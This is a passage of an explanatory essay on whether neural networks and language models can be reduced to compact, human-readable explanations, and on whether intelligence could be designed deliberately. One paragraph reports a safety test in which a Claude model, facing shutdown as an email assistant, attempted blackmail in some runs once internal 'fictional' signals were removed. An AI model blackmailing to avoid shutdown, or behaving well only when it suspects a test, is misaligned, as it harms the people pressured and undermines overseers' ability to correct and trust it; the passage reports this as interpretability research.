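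If they were right, a method that produced Casper's rule would have given a wrong explanation of the network. Compiled networks avoid this difficulty, but they aren't produced by training, so success on them is only limited evidence that a method will work on trained networks.

### Measuring the complexity of weights

We might hope to detect that a network contains a short algorithm without having to find it. In May 2026, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, proposed a way to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of a network's weights during training. No program can compute this quantity exactly, so they look for regularities in small pieces:

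1. Round each weight to a whole number that takes 8 bits.
2. Split the weights into eight layers of 0s and 1s, with the first bit of every weight in one layer, the second bit in the next, and so on.
3. Cut each layer into blocks of four by four bits.
4. Look up each different block in a table based on the output of huge numbers of small Turing machines. Blocks that these machines print often count as simple.
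5. Add up the values, with a small extra charge for repeated blocks, and divide by the result for random bits.

Image classifiers trained on more examples had higher accuracy and lower complexity by this measure. Complexity rose again when a network began to overfit, improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. Almost all of the reduction was in the first few bits of each weight. The last few bits looked random, and rounding them away usually lowered accuracy little.

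The reductions seem modest. According to one passage, the largest classifier's complexity fell to about 5 per cent of its initial value, but a table gives 95.5 per cent for a trained network, so the passage should probably read "by about 5 per cent". Ordinary file compression, which does produce a shorter description that anyone can check, showed no meaningful connection with learning.

The estimate also doesn't account for where blocks are, only for which ones occur and how often. If we cut the weights into four-by-four patches and shuffled them, the network would almost certainly stop working, but its estimated complexity would stay the same. There are only 65,536 possible blocks, and one layer of bits from a network with 13.7 million weights contains about 856,000, so nearly every possible block may turn up in a large network. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate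 becomes less informative when that happens, and that it ignores any connection between the layers of bits. A falling estimate is evidence that training has made the weights more regular, but it doesn't establish that a short program could produce them, nor does a high estimate rule out such a program.

They also tried the method on grokking, using modular arithmetic with p = 97. The network fitted its training examples within a few passes through the data but took about 1,000 passes to get new examples right. Its estimated complexity stayed high in between, started to fall once the network got new examples right, and then kept falling. In Nanda and colleagues' similar network, the trigonometric method had been forming for thousands of passes before results on new pairs improved. If the same happened here, the estimate reflected the algorithm only after the algorithm had come to dominate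 the network's output.

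## Can a large language model be reduced to an explanation people can follow?

Nobody has explained a whole large language model in a form people can read, but researchers have explained some of what these models do. The explanations vary greatly in length. A small model that OpenAI trained to be easy to study closes quotation marks with a circuit of nine connections, all of which people can follow. Llama 3 8B, an ordinary Meta model with eight billion weights, seems to rely on about 3,200 neurons to subtract one number from another, and most of these neurons follow their own rough rules.

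### Sparse autoencoders

Working out what each neuron does often fails to explain a language model, because the same neuron responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a particular pattern across many internal values.

Two internal values are enough for an example. They can hold three concepts:

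A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the two values are (−1, 1.73), the model is representing concept B with strength 2. We couldn't tell this from the first value alone, since B and C both make it negative. The arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together. When all three are equally strong, they cancel out and both values are zero.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such directions. It turns a list of internal values, x, into a much longer list of features, f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

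f = max(0, W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Training adjusts the weights W and b to reduce the sum of the rebuilding error, ‖x − x̂‖², and a penalty for active features. The penalty keeps nearly all features at zero at any moment. In the example above, f would be (0, 2, 0). Researchers then read texts in which a feature is active and name the feature, for example "Golden Gate Bridge".

Naming a feature doesn't explain how the model uses it. Samuel Marks and colleagues therefore joined features into circuits, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these circuits needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. At ten seconds per connection, reading a circuit with 200,000 connections would take about 14 working weeks.

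The features' reconstruction of the activity, x̂, also never matches x exactly, and the part it misses may matter. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Google DeepMind gave the method a lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results.

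### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph explains one output at a time. Researchers replace part of the model with sparse features that imitate what its layers compute. They run this version on a single prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Because they hold attention fixed, taking for granted which earlier words the model drew on at each point, the contributions add up.

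Suppose the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model's score for "8" is 10 (the figures are invented). A feature for spiders has a strength of 3.5, and each unit adds 2 to the score, so it contributes 7. A feature for counting contributes 1. The other 2 points come from activity that the features don't capture. Going back a step, we might find that 3 units of the spider feature's strength came from "webs" and 0.5 from "animal". This would be a short and quite satisfying account of the answer, with a fifth of the score unexplained.

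Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used graphs like this in 2025 to study various behaviours in commercial models. Gao and colleagues note that the graphs do not fully explain attention, so in the spider example they wouldn't show why the model attended to the earlier word "webs". A later method makes some progress on this, but its explanations of attention are rarely simple.

The other weakness is that the connections between features are very noisy when researchers calculate them for all prompts at once. To get a clean graph, they have to make a new one for each prompt, and nobody has a short way of combining these graphs into an account of the model.

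### Models with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models that would be simpler from the start. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could, fixing the removed parts at their average values. They stopped when the remaining circuit gave the right answer a probability of roughly 86 per cent.

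In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It works like this:

1. One neuron in an early layer detects a quotation mark of either kind.
2. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the text, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
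4. The sign of the copied signal decides which mark the model writes.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and does the task almost perfectly. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so 32 of those do something else or nothing.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a list within a list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 symbols but only 0.02 among 100. The complete model and ordinary models of similar ability all made this mistake. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it led to a correct prediction about inputs that the researchers had not used to find it.

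The bracket circuit is more complicated than it sounds, though. The parts in the explanation have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts the researchers left out have another 1,217.

On average, circuits in these sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text equally well. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to train a leading model this way. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single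 quotation mark.

These explanations cover a few tasks that researchers chose because they looked simple. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how many individual weights they could explain across all the text a model handles. They set one weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python tests meant to identify where in the text those changes occurred. A test passed if restoring the weight only where the test applied repaired at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25 per cent.

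| Model | Weights explained on the original text | Weights reliably explained on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model 85 per cent of the remaining weights have no reliable explanation. For Pythia-70m, about 29 out of 30 explanations that looked right on the original text proved unreliable. The tests also cover only when a weight matters, and we would want to know more than that.

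### Scoring an explanation by its length

A list of these Python tests would be much longer than the model. A weight takes about 16 bits to store, and its location in the network takes perhaps another 30. A test of 80 characters takes 640 bits. The list might still teach us something, but it wouldn't be a compact description unless many of the tests followed a common pattern.

We can score a sparse autoencoder in a similar way, by counting the bits in everything someone would need to recover the model's activity:

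total length = dictionary of features + list of active features + remaining errors.

*Interpretability as compression*, a 2024 paper that *Evaluating Explanations* cites, applies description length to sparse autoencoders. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 layers and represents each position in a text with 4,096 numbers per layer. Suppose a dictionary for one layer has a million features, a typical order of magnitude, and we store every number in 8 bits.

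The dictionary has to list 4,096 numbers for each feature, which takes about 33 billion bits in total. Dictionaries for all 32 layers would take about 1,050 billion bits, or about eight times the 128 billion bits that the model's eight billion weights take at 16 bits each.

They could still give us a shorter description of the model's activity if we use them on enough text. Writing out the activity at one position directly takes 32,768 bits. If 100 features are active, we can name each one in 20 bits and give its strength in 8, for a total of 2,800 bits. We also have to record the errors, which reduces the saving.

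Suppose the features leave 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the errors follow a bell curve. Recording an error then takes about 1.16 fewer bits than recording the original number, since ½ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.16. Over 4,096 numbers, this saves about 4,760 bits. The list of features takes 2,800 bits, so the net saving is fewer than 2,000 bits per position, and we would need about 17 million positions to offset the length of the dictionary. If the features leave half the variance unexplained, we save only 2,048 bits on the errors, which is less than the list takes, so the description would be longer than if we had used no dictionary.

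A dictionary of features can be useful even if it is longer than the model, because someone studying a single answer only has to look up the features that were active. An explanation can also score well without being readable, like a compressed computer file. But scoring explanations keeps us from calling one simple just because each of its entries is simple.

### How language models do arithmetic

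A very short program can do subtraction, and people could write down the methods that small networks learned for modular addition. We might expect a large language model to have learned something similar.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that Llama 3 8B and three other models do arithmetic in a more complicated way. To locate the parts involved in a problem such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the answer changed. The circuit they found accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance by their measure. In the later layers, 200 neurons per layer, or about 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce correct answers.

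Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Here is a simplified version of how such rules could combine to give 158:

| Rule | Answers that fit every rule so far |
|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| The result ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
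| The result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4 | 158, 178 |
| The result is between 140 and 165 | 158 |

In the real model, each rule only adds to the scores of some answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total, so no single rule has to be reliable. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they found that it was already the model's main method early in training.

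The researchers matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to some type of rule. The rules describe these neurons only approximately, because a neuron counted as a match if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60 per cent with those the rule predicted.

Other researchers see more order in the same kind of model. *Close enough?* (2026) reviews evidence that language models represent numbers with waves of different lengths, using long waves for the approximate size of an answer and short ones for its remainders. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models work digit by digit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found clear waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 20 in Llama's activity while it added two numbers. Similar patterns appeared when the model answered questions about hours, months and weekdays, which suggests it uses some of the same machinery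 for all of these tasks.

These findings may be less contradictory than they seem. A wave that repeats every 10 identifies the last digit, as does a rule such as "the result ends in 8". A long wave can give much the same information as a rule about a range. As with the Clock and the Pizza, whether we call this one algorithm or many rules depends partly on how much detail we include. But Nikankin and colleagues think waves are only part of a more complex mechanism.

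The way a model writes numbers also affects which representations it learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch to add. When answers were too long for a single token, the models had to produce them in pieces of up to three digits, each a sum modulo 1,000. These models learned circular representations like those in the small modular addition networks. When every answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representations varied randomly with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

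How compactly a large set of rules can be described depends on how regular the rules are. If each of the roughly 2,900 rules that Nikankin and colleagues identified for one operation took about 30 bits to state, the full list would take about 87,000 bits. A table of every subtraction with numbers up to 1,000 and no negative answers would take about 5 million bits, and the weights of the 3,200 neurons take more than 400 million. The list would be much shorter than either, but far longer than the single line of code a programmer would write.

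If the rules are mostly ranges and remainders, we could replace much of the list with a sentence or two on how to generate the rules. This is plausible for arithmetic, because the answers are regular. But rules that store separate facts, such as what balloons are made of, may have no description much shorter than the full list.

### A shared space of words

Even if a model contains many thousands of partial rules, it might pass information between them in a simple way. In July 2026 Anthropic published evidence of this in its Claude models. For *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in a model's activity affects what it is likely to say then or later. For each layer they calculated

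J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

where h is the activity at that layer, h_final is the activity at the last layer, and the average covers 1,000 texts. Multiplying a layer's activity by J, and then by the table the model normally uses to choose words, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. Researchers can then read the activity as a ranked list of words.

When Claude read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping patterns produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in two Claude models and 54 per cent in a smaller one.

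About 25 of these word patterns are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity. But they seem to have a disproportionate effect on its answers. In one experiment, the researchers split their representation of each unspoken concept into a part made of word patterns and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of cases, but in only 6 per cent when they also stopped the swap from affecting the word patterns.

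Different parts of the model can use the same pattern. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked only 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked least well for numbers.

These results suggest that the model is organised more simply than we would guess from its billions of weights. For some two-step questions, a short list of words may summarise the model's activity well enough for us to predict the next step without following every neuron. The theory that inspired the work describes a similarly simple organisation, in which specialised parts of the brain share information through a common workspace. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace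 in Language Models* includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop that theory.

However, much of what the model does does not depend on these words. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position across many layers, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

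The list can also show the results of a calculation without showing how the model did it. As Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the list in that order. To learn how it got 21 from 4 and 17, we would still need to know its rules for arithmetic. The method also covers only concepts named by a single token, so it probably gives an incomplete picture even of the shared space.

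### The smallest circuit

Proving that a circuit is the shortest explanation of its kind can be far harder than finding the circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies sufficient circuits, which are sets of neurons that give the same output as the whole network after we remove all the other neurons. A network with only 200 neurons has 2²⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

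Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard, even if the circuit only has to work for one input. The running time of every known method explodes on the worst networks, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder still. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit is allowed to exceed the smallest possible size by a fixed number of neurons. The proofs are about simple layered networks, but transformers contain networks of this kind.

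It is easier to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron that we know it can't do without. We can put the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one after another. The full network gives the right output and, we can assume, an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron changes the output from right to wrong. We can find such a point by testing the network with half the neurons removed, then testing the middle of whichever half contains a change, and so on. For 1,000 neurons this takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular search tools often find circuits of this sort, which would explain why those tools' results vary so much.

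The hardness results apply to the worst possible networks, and trained ones may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also show that finding a circuit that works on one input can be turned into a standard logic problem, which existing solvers often handle well in practice. Researchers can also make the network easier to search, as Gao and colleagues did. And they don't need to find the smallest explanation, since one with 12 nodes would be good even if 11 were enough.

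Several circuits may explain the same behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that researchers can arrive at different circuits depending on how they do the analysis, and that disabling a random circuit sometimes has a similar effect to disabling the one they identified. If so, finding a small circuit that explains the behaviour isn't enough to show that the model uses it.

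### The dispute over interpretability

Hendrycks and Hiscott think trying to explain models neuron by neuron is a mistake. They compare a leading model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation people could hold in mind would take up less than a kilobyte, less than a billionth of the size. They argue that if such an explanation existed, we could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

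This is a good argument that no paragraph could reproduce everything a model does. Companies spend vast sums running their models and would use such a paragraph instead if they had one. The argument is less convincing against an explanation that leaves out the facts a model has learned. For example, a page might describe how a model looks up the capital of a country without listing any capitals.

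Their stronger point is that short explanations fail in unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety. In one of their examples, researchers thought they knew what one neuron in the language model BERT responded to, until they tried different texts and found that it responded to something else. In another, a DeepMind team spent months on a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla and found a group of neurons involved in a particular task, but these neurons did the task less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured the same problem more recently, and it appears as the large drop between the two columns of their results.

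Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns across many neurons and use them to detect or change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks has worked on this approach, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. The approach also overlaps with later work by its opponents, since Gurnee and colleagues study these patterns too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was much more hopeful in an April 2025 essay, where he looked forward to something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the field on philosophical grounds, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that we can assess how faithful an explanation is to the model. But a good explanation could still be thousands of pages long. Gao and colleagues admit that capable models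 may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Another reply is that we don't need to explain the whole model. In late 2025 some laboratories moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to more practical goals. Gao and colleagues suggested saving computation by "seeking to understand less", for example by training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one only on a narrow subject such as deception.

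Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a safety test in which Claude, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But Gurnee and colleagues noticed that patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active inside the model as it read the emails. When they removed about 30 such patterns, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. They had found a hidden tendency without explaining most of the model. They warn, however, that a model could carry out a well-practised kind of misbehaviour without activating patterns for suspicious words, so the absence of these patterns would not prove that it is safe.

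The evidence in late 2026 favours Hendrycks and Hiscott on whether a complete and compact explanation is possible. Researchers still disagree about how language models add, and they can reliably explain only a small minority of the weights even in models designed to be explained. But the case for partial explanations has become stronger since May 2025, when Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Researchers have since used a circuit to predict a mistake that ordinary models also make, and used a list of words to uncover a tendency to blackmail. It is much less clear that anyone could rely on these methods when the stakes are high, because exchanging one word pattern for another still fails on about three in ten simple questions.

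## Could people design an intelligence deliberately?

People already build language models that nobody can fully explain, so they may be able to build an intelligent system without understanding the finished product. How deliberate the design is depends on which parts they write themselves. They can write the contents of a mind by hand, fact by fact, or write a procedure that learns them. They can also write a program that searches for the learning procedure, and then they may understand neither the procedure nor what it learns.

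### Cyc

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the best-known attempt to write down common sense by hand. He thought AI programs failed so easily outside their specialities because they lacked everyday knowledge that people rarely state, such as the fact that you have to be awake to eat. His staff entered facts like this in a formal language based on logic, and a program called an inference engine drew conclusions from them. For example, it can combine "every tree is a plant" with "plants die eventually" to conclude that trees die eventually.

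A statement can be true in one context and false in another. For example, vampires exist in the novel Dracula but not in reality. Cyc's staff therefore sorted statements into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions, so that the inference engine could answer questions about a novel without running into contradictions.

Lenat expected Cyc to eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading ordinary text. In 1986 he estimated that reaching that point would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the totals at about 30 million rules and 2,000 person-years. Some customers paid for Cyc, but it never read well enough to take over the work of adding knowledge from its staff.

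This is strong evidence against writing the contents of a mind by hand, though it comes from a single project. We can't tell from it whether common sense is too large to write down or logic is the wrong notation. Size alone could explain the failure. At 100 bytes per rule, 30 million rules come to 3 gigabytes. By Lillicrap and Kording's figures, a person may know ten times that much about familiar kinds of object.

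### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods with more computing power keep overtaking these systems. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go programs followed the same pattern twenty years later, using search and learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained hand-written knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

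Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. For example, hand-written knowledge might make a program as good as a simpler one with 30 times as much computing. If the price of computing halves every two years, the simpler program catches up in about ten years. Most research projects are shorter than that, so adding knowledge looks like the better choice to researchers. Adding knowledge can also make a program so complicated that it benefits less from extra computing later.

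Rich Sutton concludes in "The Bitter Lesson" that people should stop trying to write down the contents of minds, which he calls "irredeemably complex", and build in only the methods that can discover those contents. If he is right, a complex intelligence could have a compact design.

The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites later studies that fit the pattern. One reviewed twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference. Another found that general techniques for stabilising training improved reinforcement learning significantly more than techniques designed specifically for it.

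But the winning systems contained more human knowledge than Sutton's account suggests. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, reported that it judged positions by about 8,000 features. Sutton himself mentions that vision networks use convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that people still had to design an architecture for each kind of problem and assemble the training data. Transformers now handle text, pictures and sound, which weakens his point about architectures, but people still have to assemble the training data.

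Language models may not be an example of the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computing, but they learn from text that people wrote. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described this as a weakness and predicted that systems that learn from their own experience would overtake language models.

In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist DeLong (2025) accepts that the pattern has held for seventy years but asks which problems it holds for. In all four of Sutton's cases, a program can make millions of attempts and get a clear score for each. It is much less obvious that more computing would beat human knowledge where attempts are expensive or people disagree on the score.

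### Search against hand construction

Busy beavers let us compare design with search directly. Milton Green designed the early record holders using his own recursive method. His six-state machine of 1964, which BusyBeaverWiki lists as one of an infinite family, ran for 436 steps. The best five-state machine, which Marxen and Buntrock found by computer search, has one state fewer but runs about 100,000 times longer.

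In a comment on Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, the programmer Nick Drozd gives a more recent example. Someone called Wythagoras had built a seven-state record holder by extending a six-state machine that Pavel Kropitz found. In 2022 Shawn Ligocki and Kropitz found new six-state machines that ran longer than the seven-state one. Drozd concludes that constructing a champion "will never work".

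Search also turned up the four-state machines that count in base 4, which Machlin and Stout think most people would struggle to design.

These examples show that a program can be very short and still very hard to find. Anyone could have written down the 56 bits of today's six-state record holder in 1964, but it is one of about 6 × 10¹⁶ six-state tables, and nothing about it stands out until someone analyses what it does. A short design for intelligence could be equally hard to find, and its length would be no guide to how long the search would take.

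However, a contest for long running times is a poor model of engineering. The winner can do anything on its tape, so its running time can depend on accidents of arithmetic that no designer would think of. An engineer needs a machine that does a particular job and some reason to believe that it does. Hand construction has been much better at producing such machines. People designed the 25-state machine that tests Goldbach's conjecture, and they could not have found it by checking every 25-state table, since there are about 10¹⁰⁰ of them.

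Drozd suspects that such designs are also far from the minimum size. When the smallest known machine whose halting ZF cannot settle had 745 states, he called that "comically high" and guessed that the true minimum was about 10. The record has since fallen to 215, so he was right that much smaller machines were possible. But another commenter on the same post expected simpler machines to be harder to prove anything about. We know what a constructed machine does because someone built it to do that.

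### Baum's compact program

Eric Baum, a computer scientist, argued in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?* that the mind is a compact program and that evolution needed an enormous amount of computation to find it. In outline:

1. A short program that fits a great many observations has probably captured something real about the world, so it will also work in new situations.
2. The genome is tiny compared with the range of situations an animal can handle. It must therefore exploit regularities in the world, such as the fact that matter comes in objects.
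3. Finding short programs that fit a lot of data is computationally hard, and evolution paid for the search with the lives of a vast number of creatures.

A standard calculation supports the first step. Suppose a program is wrong in more than 1 per cent of cases. The chance that it still gets m random examples right is less than 0.99ᵐ. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of up to k bits, so the chance that any faulty one among them passes is less than

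2ᵏ⁺¹ × 0.99ᵐ.

If k is 1,000 and m is 100,000, this probability is less than one in 10¹³⁵, so a 1,000-bit program that gets every example right is almost certainly a good one. If k is a million, the formula gives no guarantee. Any equally small list of candidates would give the same guarantee if it were chosen before anyone saw the data, so shortness is only one way to choose the list, as with Solomonoff's method.

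Large neural networks are a difficult case for Baum's argument because they work on new examples even though their weights often take up far more bits than this formula allows. He could reply that the weights contain a shorter program, as Goldblum and colleagues' compressed image networks suggest, but nobody has shown this for a whole language model.

The third step is also weaker than it looks. Evolution found an intelligent design, so its search gives us an upper limit on how much searching is needed, but a smaller search might also succeed. Evolution optimised for reproduction, and most of the creatures in the search were not being tested for intelligence in particular. Developers now train language models in months, though they start from text written by humans, whose intelligence had already evolved.

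### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether intelligence depends mainly on architecture or on content. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into architecture could make a system vastly more intelligent. He pointed out that human brains are similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build rockets. A small team, or an AI system that improved its own design, might therefore gain a very large lead over everyone else.

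Hanson thought that most of a mind's power comes from a great many separately useful pieces of knowledge and skill. In his view, humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because they could share what they learned and so accumulate culture. He expected AI to improve through many contributions from many groups. He praised Lenat's Cyc project in a post because Lenat had taken content seriously.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from its rules without studying any human games. Yudkowsky saw this as a simple architecture overtaking decades of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go was a single narrow game with unusually simple rules, so success at it was weak evidence about the complexity of a general mind.

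Most leading language models of 2025 and 2026 share one architecture, and the core of a program that trains such a model fits into 200 lines. The same design learns to translate, write software and answer medical questions without anyone adding a module for each. Yudkowsky's side of the debate predicted this better.

But the design is useless without trillions of tokens of text, which contain a large share of the culture that Hanson had in mind. People also still add content deliberately. According to the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, more than 25,000 people work full-time on training data for language models, reviewing failures and suggesting better answers. Together they do as much work in a month as Cyc's staff did in the project's whole history.

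Hanson was therefore right about how much content a general system needs, but wrong to see Cyc as a promising way to supply it. Yudkowsky was right that a compact architecture could be very general. The evidence so far gives less support to his expectation that one insight would put a small team far ahead, because several companies build comparable models and their progress has depended heavily on data and computing. It would be hard to refute either position with these models alone, since every leading system has both a good architecture and a lot of content. A better test would be to train a much older architecture on today's data with the same amount of computing, and to train a current one on data from twenty years ago.

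### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

If Iris van Rooij and her co-authors are right, nobody can build a human-like mind by training a system on data in any realistic amount of time. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who can collect perfect examples of how people behave in different situations. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that satisfies

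Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The program has to beat guessing by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like in each situation, a random guess is human-like 1 per cent of the time, and a program that manages 1.1 per cent might be good enough. Dr. Ingenia's method may even fail most of the time, as long as it succeeds reasonably often.

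The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive random strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Someone promises that either a small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. We have to say which. Van Rooij and colleagues use a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara to show that this is intractable. They then argue as follows:

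1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Run it many times and test the programs it produces on new strings.
4. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will probably produce a program that beats chance. If not, they will all score about 50 per cent.
5. We could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

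Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like in easy tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They consider the real problem even harder, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and an easy target.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the flaw in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method only had to learn human behaviour, but the proof gives it arbitrary strings and labels. If the method fails to learn those, it scores about 50 per cent in both cases, and we learn nothing about Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof works only for a method that can learn every pattern a fast program can generate. Theorists have known since the 1980s that some of these patterns are too hard to learn.

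The same argument would imply that no computer can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that type are hard in the worst case. Some puzzles of that type have a special structure that makes them easy.

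Repairing the proof would require defining human behaviour mathematically and showing that it includes patterns that can't be learned. One idea is that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones that scramble information beyond recovery. But if the training data include their notes, the algorithm may be easy to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, nobody could learn the pattern, and this would have little bearing on intelligence. The proof would also have to account for inductive biases, because a learner whose assumptions suit human behaviour may succeed where a blind search would fail.

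Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, though it leaves open whether learning human cognition is feasible, and he doesn't claim otherwise. Children learn to behave like people within a few years, so at least one kind of learner has suitable biases. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution produced those biases through an enormous amount of trial and error, which would bring their position close to Baum's. Besides, their theorem is about imitating human behavior, and a system could be very capable without behaving like a person.

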